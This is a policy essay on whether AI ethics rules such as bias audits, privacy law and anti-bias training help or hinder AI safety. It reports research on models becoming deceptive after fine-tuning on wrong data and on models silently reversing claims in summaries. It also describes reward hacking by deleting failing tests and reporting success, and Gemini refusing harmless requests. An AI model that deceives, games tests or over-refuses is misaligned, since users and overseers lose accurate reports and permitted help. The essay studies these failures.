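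The strongest open models now come from China. In the May data for Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, compared with 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025. A US ban on publishing weights would not have bound Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, and nothing suggests that their releases depended on Mozilla's support. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, China Tech Bite, 2026) reports that, as of October, the United States had not put these models' developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models.

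A critic could reply that early American restrictions might have set an example for China, or given Chinese companies less published work to build on. Both are possible, but the critic would have to explain why China would have followed that example when its companies gain so much from offering cheap alternatives to closed American models.

Hugging Face may have contributed more by hosting models than by signing letters. Its website makes open models, including Chinese ones, easy to find and download. If it refused to host models that failed a safety test, casual users would have more trouble getting them, but determined users could still download them from Chinese websites or copy them from one another.

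## Do bias, privacy and audit rules hinder safety research and testing?

Finding out what a model can do, whether it is open or closed, takes skilled staff, legal permission and data. A critic could argue that the rules ethics advocates want make all of these scarcer. Bias audits might use up people and money that would otherwise go into safety. Companies might avoid tests whose results could be used against them in court, and privacy rules might require the deletion of records that safety researchers need. This is the most direct form of the charge, because a rule that stops a useful test damages safety work immediately, however voters or politicians react.

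### The cost of compliance

The forum post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* argues that governments are too incompetent and too beholden to special interests to make AI safer through regulation. One reader replied that even a clumsy law would slow AI down. They gave the example of a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they said was aimed at issues like privacy and bias. They expected it to move resources from capabilities work to compliance and audits. If that is right, and slower progress is safer, compliance costs reduce existential risk. For the rules to increase that risk, companies would have to take the resources from safety work instead.

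Training a frontier model doesn't make a developer subject to most bias rules. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, puts its duties on employers and employment agencies. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues explain in *Auditing Work* (2024) that the law places no duty on the companies that build the tools, mainly because a city has little power over firms based elsewhere. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require notices about AI and ban its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). OpenAI would have to obey such laws when hiring, as a bank would. Colorado's abandoned law did cover developers, but only if their systems made or shaped consequential decisions.

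The EU's rules for high-risk systems reach more companies that build AI. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting them would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. According to a study for the Commission, a company with no quality-management system might also have to spend up to €330,000 to set one up. Those sums could hurt a small firm, but they are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. However, the estimates predate ChatGPT and concern products such as hiring software. Auditing everything a general-purpose model might do to every protected group would cost much more.

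Few figures on staffing are available. In August 2024, Fortune reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. According to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven in 2022, and the company laid off the rest in March 2023. Two teams are too few to settle the matter, but if bias work had been taking staff from safety work, ethics teams would probably have grown. Both teams shrank while their companies were hurrying to release products, and before most of the rules existed.

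Bias and safety work are most likely to compete for the people who evaluate models. Developers often report results on bias and biological weapons together in a model's system card, the document they publish with it. A common bias test, BBQ, has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions that a computer can ask and mark, so running it takes little time from the specialists who spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a weapon. A full outside audit for discrimination would take more work. The American testing centre is so poorly funded that it might well have to drop other work to do one, but it has no duty to test for discrimination.

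### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best available evidence of what a compulsory bias audit does in practice. Groves and colleagues say that many civil rights advocates had pushed New York to regulate algorithms, so the ethics community is partly responsible for the law. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The yearly audit must cover race and sex, and the employer must post the results on its website and notify applicants. An employer that breaks the law can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

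That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits at 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The employers were a random sample, drawn mostly from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

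| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

This doesn't mean 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent their notices only to people who applied. More importantly, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check that decision.

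Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that when nobody can find an audit, it is unclear whether the employer should have had one. They emailed the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply.

Ethics groups had predicted the problem. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules and found that civil society groups often asked officials to drop the test of how heavily an employer relies on a tool, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted the city to keep the test, and the city did. The auditors and other experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also blamed lobbying by software companies and large employers for the narrow definition.

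Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible.

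Because compliance is low, the law has probably not used up much money or expertise. An employer that decides it is exempt has paid for little more than a lawyer's opinion. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public audit reports as of November 2024. Some employers will have paid for audits they never published, so the total number of audits is higher, but nothing suggests a burden large enough to affect the supply of AI safety researchers.

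The same evidence weakens the case for the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Some auditors saw a side benefit. One told Groves and colleagues that the audits got clients to think about responsible AI and document their systems in one place. The city has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so both the burden and the benefit may grow.

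### Results that companies want to hide

New York's law better supports the idea that legal risk discourages openness. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.7. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate unlawful discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool with any ratio as long as it publishes the number, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published 0.7 against the employer.

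Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine of them below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Another employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

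Employers with good results may be more willing to publish, though some of the measurements could also be wrong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city largely let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

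Companies have a strong incentive to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. A law that ethics advocates had sought therefore seems to have given some companies a reason to conceal what they knew. But these companies had run the tests, so the law discouraged publication rather than testing.

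A frontier developer could have similar worries. If it released a model that its own tests had shown could help someone make a pathogen, the test results would be damaging evidence after an attack. But this legal risk comes from ordinary negligence law, and frontier safety laws can add to it. The forum post about unsafe regulation predicts that companies will avoid costly re-certification by passing off a more capable and more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX. That is an objection to licensing frontier models, a policy that safety advocates are more likely than ethics advocates to want.

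Legislators can reduce the problem by making the tests compulsory, so that a company can't protect itself by not testing. They can also offer a safe harbour, so that a company that tests honestly doesn't become liable just because of what it found. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered one to employers that publish their audits.

### Britain's ban on testing for abuse imagery

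British law on child abuse imagery shows that a rule against harmful content can stop a safety test altogether. To find out whether an image model will produce such material, a tester has to ask for it. If the model's safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image and could go to prison.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for AI-generated child abuse material, or faced significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers couldn't identify when their safeguards had failed or check that a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets such images taken down, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

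On 12 November 2025 ministers proposed a defence for authorised testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to break them, charge a fee for the authorisation and withdraw it.

Parliament passed the testing defence as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force that June. The Act also makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make or possess a tool designed to produce child abuse images, so researchers studying such a tool would need protection too. The UK government's *Crime and Policing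 Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet, explains that ministers can use the defence to let relevant organisations possess one. Before anyone is authorised, ministers must write regulations, get Parliament's approval for them, and then choose the testers.

This obstacle did not come from AI ethics advocacy. Britain banned indecent photographs of children in 1978 to protect children, decades before anyone campaigned about bias in AI. The case shows that a content law can unintentionally block testing, and that legislators can fix the problem without legalising the content.

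It has no close counterpart among bias rules. A researcher who asks a chatbot to rank job applicants by race, to see whether it refuses, doesn't commit a crime if it answers. The nearest equivalent for mass-casualty weapons is secrecy law. Much of what is known about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company can't freely write its own test of whether a model can provide it. Anthropic has worked with the American government's nuclear security agency on such tests.

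### Privacy rules and records of what models do

Safety teams often want to keep data that privacy law requires companies to delete. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need or keeping it longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. But someone planning an attack might spread harmless-looking questions over several months, and an investigator would need the old conversations to see the pattern.

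In 2025, a lawsuit brought requirements to delete data into conflict with a requirement to keep it. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. On 13 May, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its commitments to users, but it had to keep the logs in the meantime. Its duty to save new logs ended on 26 September.

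The order concerned copyright and gave OpenAI's safety staff no new power to read conversations, but it shows what a 30-day limit ordinarily removes. A user might spend ten weeks asking about the steps needed to make a pathogen, deleting each chat the same day, with nothing looking suspicious until an automatic filter flags the last question. If the company erases deleted chats after exactly 30 days, it has already lost the chats from the first 40 of the 70 days, and the rest may not be enough to show what the user was doing.

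Privacy law lets companies keep some records. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. Companies can also argue that they have a legitimate interest in preventing misuse. In 2025, when Anthropic's filters flagged a conversation, its policy was to keep the conversation for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. The records that get deleted are those that nobody had reason to suspect. Losing them weakens monitoring, though companies have never shown how many plots they would catch by keeping everything. Keeping everything would also create a store of intimate conversations that thieves and governments could try to obtain.

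The conflict matters less for research on loss of control. When an agent breaks out of a test, the record consists mostly of commands and messages that the software produced, with little personal data. Ethics advocates also do not always want records deleted. Many of them supported the EU's AI Act, which requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

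Bias auditors themselves have had more trouble with sensitive data. An auditor can't measure discrimination without knowing applicants' race and sex. Groves and colleagues heard about clients who did not collect this information "because it’s sensitive" and then claimed that their tools could not be biased. Software companies withheld data because it was sensitive or, in their view, proprietary, and non-disclosure agreements also hindered auditors. New York's rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' demographics, but interviewees said that people still inferred race and sex from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

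European legislators dealt with part of this problem by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Legislators could write a similarly narrow exception for safety monitoring, with limits on who may read the records and how long developers may keep them.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Developers also hinder independent research through their terms of service, which often forbid people to make a model misbehave, even though testers have to try to do this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages such work. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and responsibly disclose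 what they find. More than 100 people, including Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow known for auditing facial recognition, supported the request in an open letter.

Researchers who study bias also sought an exemption from the US copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks on software, so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because it thought the companies' terms of service were the real obstacle. An exemption would have helped anyone testing a model's safeguards, whatever harm they were studying.

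Ethics researchers have also contributed methods. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru, Raji and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Frontier developers' system cards grew out of this idea, and SB 53 lets companies use a system card or model card to publish the information it requires. In 2020 Raji, Mitchell, Gebru and others set out a procedure for companies to audit their own systems at each stage before release. The procedure came from work on fairness and accountability, but safety researchers now propose auditing frontier developers using much of the same documentation.

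Longpre led a second proposal in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with authors from both communities. They included Alondra Nelson, who had overseen Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who works on frontier regulation. The proposal recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who report them, and a way to pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. A researcher could use the same form to report a chatbot that gives Black patients worse medical advice and one that explains how to make a nerve agent.

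## Do anti-bias rules push developers to train dishonest models?

An audit can show a company how biased its system is, but reducing the bias usually requires changing the system. Elon Musk thinks such changes can teach an AI to lie. In December 2022 he tweeted that "the danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*).

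He explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To Musk, making an AI politically correct means programming it to say things it doesn't believe, or giving it contradictory assumptions, and this could "make it go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from learning what it is. On Musk's reading, HAL therefore decides to take them there dead.

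Donald Trump made a related complaint in his July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes" and called it "an existential threat to reliable AI". The threat he described is to AI's reliability, and the order does not suggest that DEI could lead to human extinction. His December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) applied the complaint to Colorado's discrimination law.

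The argument that these rules increase existential risk therefore works only if Trump's complaint about them and Musk's prediction about what lying does to a machine are both right. A powerful model that deceived its supervisors about its own behaviour would certainly be dangerous.

### The Gemini images

Google's Gemini chatbot is the usual example of a model trained to put diversity before truth. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) recounts how users found in February 2024 that Gemini's new image generator drew Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Trump's order cites similar pictures of the Pope and America's founders.

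Google stopped Gemini's image generator from drawing people about three weeks after launching it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan blamed two mistakes. Google had tuned Gemini so that someone who asked for a picture of football players might see people of several ethnicities, but had not accounted for requests where that variety made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

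Raghavan mentions no law. He says Google wanted the tool to work well for users worldwide, which is a commercial reason. Colorado passed its discrimination law three months later, and that law would not have covered pictures of Vikings. Ethics researchers may still have influenced Google, because they had spent years criticising image generators that drew doctors as men and nurses as women. If so, the pressure was on Google's reputation, and repealing anti-bias laws would not have removed it.

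Other image generators can make the same mistake. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion to draw participants in historical events. Across 756 test cases, they compared plain requests with requests that also asked for diversity. The diversity instructions reduced historical accuracy by 11% on average.

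Wan and colleagues also tried giving the generator relevant facts from Wikipedia. Among other things, they measured how many of seven racial groups a picture correctly included or left out. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% with a plain request, 56.4% with one of the diversity instructions, and 69.5% with that instruction plus the facts. So the model made many errors even when nobody asked for diversity, and developers could reduce the errors while keeping the diversity instruction. The study tested instructions rather than training, and it could not include Gemini because Google had switched the feature off.

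### Fair loans and accurate predictions

Musk's argument is about belief, so it matters whether an anti-bias rule changes what a system predicts or only what people do with the prediction. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. A perfect predictor identifies all 70, and the bank lends only to them. If a new rule requires equal approval rates and the bank still wants to make 70 loans, it has to approve 35 people in each group.

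| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved before the rule | 50 | 20 |
| Approved under the rule | 35 | 35 |
| Good applicants refused under the rule | 15 | 0 |
| Bad applicants approved under the rule | 0 | 15 |

The rule hurts the bank and the 15 people it turns away, but the predictions are as accurate as before. The computer still forecasts that 15 of the approved applicants in group B won't repay, and the bank lends to them anyway.

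The bank could instead hide the conflict by altering the training data until the computer forecasts 35 repayments in each group. That would build a false forecast into the system, though the rule doesn't require it. The danger is greater with a chatbot, because people might want to make its answers to factual questions fairer. Developers who trained a chatbot to say that both groups repay equally often would be training it to say something false.

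Two well-known results show that different measures of fairness can conflict even when nobody requires equal approval rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), considered three conditions. In terms of loans, they are:

- The scores mean the same thing in each group, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay.
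- People who would repay get the same average score in both groups.
- People who would not repay get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate. The bank's perfect predictor meets all three, so the trouble in the loan example comes entirely from also requiring equal approvals.

Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) gives a formula that shows why imperfect predictors run into trouble. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, T the share of those good applicants whom the bank approves, and V the share of approved applicants who repay. Then the share of bad applicants whom the bank approves by mistake is

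F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T.

Suppose the bank uses a less accurate system for which T and V are both 80% in each group. In group A, where p is 0.5, F is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In group B, where p is 0.2, F is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The bank mistakenly lends to 10 of the 50 bad applicants in group A and 4 of the 80 in group B. To make F equal, the bank would have to let T or V differ between the groups.

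Neither result implies that a fair system has to be dishonest, because the bank can choose one measure, publish its results on the others and explain its choice. But if a law required every measure to be equal across groups that repaid at different rates, no bank with an imperfect predictor could honestly claim to comply.

### What the laws required

No enacted AI law appears to have required developers to train dishonest models, or even required equal approval rates. Stateline's *States Will Keep Pushing AI Laws Despite Trump’s Efforts to Stop Them* (2025) describes Colorado's original law as a duty to protect consumers from potential algorithmic discrimination, and the law required only reasonable care to do so. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish their results but not to equalise them.

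Older American law also limits how far employers may go to equalise results. An employer sued over a test that fails more applicants from one group can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different passing scores on the basis of race or sex. A bank that set a separate standard for each race would risk breaking fair lending law.

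Companies might still do more than the law requires. A lawyer who knows that a low ratio can attract an investigation might advise a client to aim for equal rates regardless of the data. This is the most plausible way for an anti-bias law to distort a system. But it would mostly affect systems that score applicants, and a distorted tenant-scoring program poses no existential risk.

### Does trained dishonesty spread?

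There is better evidence for Musk's prediction that bad training in one area can affect a model's behaviour in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned, or further trained, finished language models on computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved unethically in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

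Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether dishonesty also spreads. They fine-tuned several small open models on code, maths or medical advice, using correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers for each subject. They then tested the models with MASK, which asks a model a plain question to establish what it believes, then asks again in a situation that rewards a lie. For example, a model playing a salesperson might assure a customer that a product is healthy after stating elsewhere that it contains harmful substances.

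For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, training on wrong maths lowered the honesty score on one part of MASK from 56.9 to 34.3, and training on wrong medical advice lowered it from 55.1 to 38.0. Training on insecure code lowered the score on another part from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong maths did not. The table gives results from a second test, which measures how often a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning and beliefs.

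| Subject of the training | Deception rate after correct answers | After subtly wrong answers | After severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The effect is real but irregular. The model's deception rate was 26.9% before any of this training, and training on severely insecure code left that rate about the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the spread of misalignment as broad "yet uneven".

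Small amounts of bad data can make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% wrong medical answers into ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty fell by 25% and Llama's fell by 8%. However, Llama did better on the deception test with 5% bad data than with none. In another experiment, the models became more dishonest after learning from simulated conversations in which only 10% of the users were biased.

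The models in these experiments were trained on insecure code and wrong answers. The results would be a reason to worry about a model's honesty elsewhere if fairness training taught it to assert things it had good reason to think false, but a model that declines to guess a stranger's job from their race has said nothing false. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which reports similar experiments, also warns that the results may not apply to large-scale reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Companies commonly use that method to discourage biased output.

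### Tests that come close to fairness training

No published study appears to have tested whether fairness training makes a model dishonest about other things. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except for leaving the fairness examples out of one copy's data, and comparing how honestly they answer questions on unrelated subjects.

The closest experiment is in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim models accept and the other made an opposing claim. Some claims were about social groups, and others were about health, science, maths, history and politics. The researchers asked 22 models or model versions for one-sentence summaries and checked whether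 each summary reported what the document said.

Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models refused, some softened the claim, and others reversed it without telling the reader. The last is worse because the reader can't tell that the claim has changed.

Much of this behaviour appeared during preference training, when developers train a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Before that stage, the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed 6.2% of the claims it disagreed with on safety-related subjects, which include social bias. Afterwards it reversed 46.9%.

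Zahraei and colleagues then trained a smaller model with and without examples of refusals, warnings and other cautious behaviour. Its summaries on safety-related subjects were more faithful without those examples, by 7.5 percentage points after preference training. This supports part of the critics' complaint, since training the model to avoid harmful content made it misreport such content. But the researchers removed all the safety examples together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the examples about bias.

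Removing the examples also made summaries of factual and mathematical claims slightly less faithful. If safety training had taught models to misreport in general, those summaries should have become more faithful. Misreporting a document also differs from lying about the world, because a model that turns a false claim about an ethnic group into a true one misleads the reader only about what the document says.

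This kind of error could still matter for existential risk if developers relied on models to summarise what other models had done. A summariser that softened alarming material might hide the evidence its supervisors most needed. Zahraei and colleagues did not test that situation, but when they repeated the preference training with faithful summaries marked as the better answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

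Fairness researchers have also studied models that ignore real differences between groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions, some of which require a model to treat groups differently. For example, American law allows a compulsory draft of men but not of women. They tested ten models and found that existing ways of reducing bias may backfire on such questions.

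*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can recognise the relevant differences but treat everyone alike because that is simpler, which would be less worrying than lying. Ten models gave significantly better answers when asked to identify those differences before deciding. If this explanation is right, the training taught the models a crude shortcut without removing their knowledge of the differences.

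### Political pressure in the other direction

Trump's July 2025 order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It applies only to what the government buys, and companies can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model. Safety researchers could easily support the truthfulness requirement, which includes admitting uncertainty.

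But the order also puts political pressure on what models say. On the day he signed it, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order names DEI as a dogma that models must not favour, and it counts the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI. A company that wanted a government contract might therefore train its chatbot to play down good evidence of discrimination, which would be training it to lie by Musk's definition.

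Musk's company xAI has the same tools for shaping answers as its competitors. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) explains that developers can use human feedback to reward the answers they prefer. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that other companies were already discussing how to adjust their models' answers. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Fortune (2025). The episode shows that opposing political correctness is not enough to make a model safe, but not that doing so makes a model dangerous, since Fortune blames Musk's hurry to catch up with OpenAI.

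Developers also use human feedback to teach models not to help with weapons. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety examples from their model's training, its average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. A ban on training models to withhold what they know would therefore weaken protection against catastrophic misuse. Developers can avoid making models dishonest by training them to refuse openly, so users know they haven't received a full answer.

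Patel suggested to Musk that models have a more general reason to deceive people. Most training has little to do with politics. It rewards a model for solving problems, which can encourage reward hacking, such as deleting a test that the model's program fails and then reporting success. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket will blow up. Patel answered that a model could respect the laws of physics and still mislead people about what it had done. Repealing every anti-bias rule would not remove the incentive for reward hacking.

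## Do the ethics community's own proposals lower existential risk?

Some ethics advocates want to restrict the supply of the chips, electricity and data that all frontier models need for training, and others want companies to stop trying to build general AI. If slower progress gives people more time to learn how to control advanced AI, these proposals would lower existential risk, even though most of their supporters have other aims.

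### Data centres, copyright and general AI

The AI Now Institute has published a toolkit for state and local campaigners who want to stop new data centres. Campaigners mostly object to pollution, water use, higher electricity bills and the power of the companies that own the buildings. But limits on data centres would affect frontier AI more directly than most ethics proposals would, because developers need the chips in these buildings to train new models.

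Copyright has so far cost developers money without visibly slowing them. DAIR complained of data theft in its reply to the pause letter, though authors, artists and publishers have brought most of the lawsuits. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books without the authors' permission, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and raised $13 billion from investors. A ruling that required every author's consent would have been much harder to resolve with money.

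Gebru goes further than either campaign. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that engineers need to know what a product is for before they can judge whether it is safe, so nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything for everyone. They wanted developers to build systems with a defined purpose. The laboratories ignored this advice. Following it would have reduced the risk of losing control of a general AI more than any audit could, even though Gebru thinks such a system is a fantasy.

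### How delay could help

The simplest argument for slowing AI is that researchers don't yet know how to control a system much more capable than people, and extra years might let them find out. *The regulatory option*, a LessWrong post responding to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky put humanity's chances of survival near zero, makes an extreme version of this argument. It proposes an AI agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but one that would work badly by design.

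The author argues that vague wording, favours for special interests and arbitrary powers for officials would all help slow AI development, because each would waste developers' time. The author considers bias and lost jobs trivial next to extinction but would put both in the bill for the same reason. On this view, ethics advocates reduce existential risk by obstructing developers. If courts could hold OpenAI liable for discrimination, for example, its staff would spend a day each week in meetings when they might have been building a superintelligence. The author guesses that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would stop advanced AI indefinitely in at least 5% of possible worlds, but offers no evidence for the number.

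The plan fails if the rules slow safety research too much. A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, another LessWrong post, says that slowing AI is valuable "if and only if" safety research doesn't slow as well. That condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and researchers do 100 units of safety work a year, or 400 in total. A law that postpones the danger by a year and cuts each year's safety work by a tenth leaves time for 5 × 90, or 450 units. If a law lengthens the time available by a fraction d and reduces the yearly amount of safety work by a fraction c, researchers get more done whenever

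(1 + d) × (1 − c) > 1.

In the example d is 0.25, so the law helps as long as it cuts yearly safety work by less than 20%.

This calculation treats every year of research as equally useful, which may be wrong. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments against a slowdown. One is that safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, when researchers can study models much like it. If so, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. That strategy requires them to recognise the danger in time, and to stop when a competitor might not.

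Readers of *The regulatory option* worried that a bad agency would restrict the wrong organizations. One wrote that DeepMind could afford the lawyers, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might find its safety research illegal. Another answered that regulators usually intervene where a product could hurt its users, and the institute doesn't release products. That answer fits the rules ethics advocates have won. New York's hiring law, for example, wouldn't restrict the institute's research. But it doesn't restrict frontier training either, so it does little to impede superintelligence.

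### How delay could backfire

A slowdown in one country helps only until a rival elsewhere catches up. Suppose American laboratories are 24 months from a dangerous capability and Chinese laboratories are six months behind them. If an American law halves the Americans' speed, they will need 48 months, but the Chinese will still need only 30. The law postpones the danger by six months, the size of the American lead, and a Chinese laboratory reaches the capability first. Chinese open models do seem to be roughly six months behind.

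The example assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without American work to learn from. American companies accuse some of them of training on the outputs of American models, and if that is important to their progress, they would slow down too. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers are less careful than the Americans they would overtake. *The regulatory option* responds that governments copy each other's rules, and that even a few more years would be well worth gaining if the alternative is extinction. China did introduce binding rules for generative AI in 2023, although they largely control the content that models produce.

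Delay could also lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Suppose a law bans runs above a certain size for three years while factories keep making chips. If the largest run would otherwise have used four times as much computing power each year, a company could use 64 times as much as the previous record as soon as the ban ended. Researchers would have had no models of intermediate size to learn from. This argument holds only if somebody keeps paying for chips that nobody can yet use for such runs.

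This objection applies to caps on training runs, which safety advocates request more often than ethics advocates do. A limit on data centres restricts the number of machines, so fewer are available when the ban ends, unless companies build them abroad.

*Risk of AI deceleration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that governments would exempt themselves from any ban and continue the research in secret. Some might try, but they would need the chips and many of the engineers that companies now have, and large data centres are hard to hide, so secret work would probably go more slowly.

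### Has work moved elsewhere?

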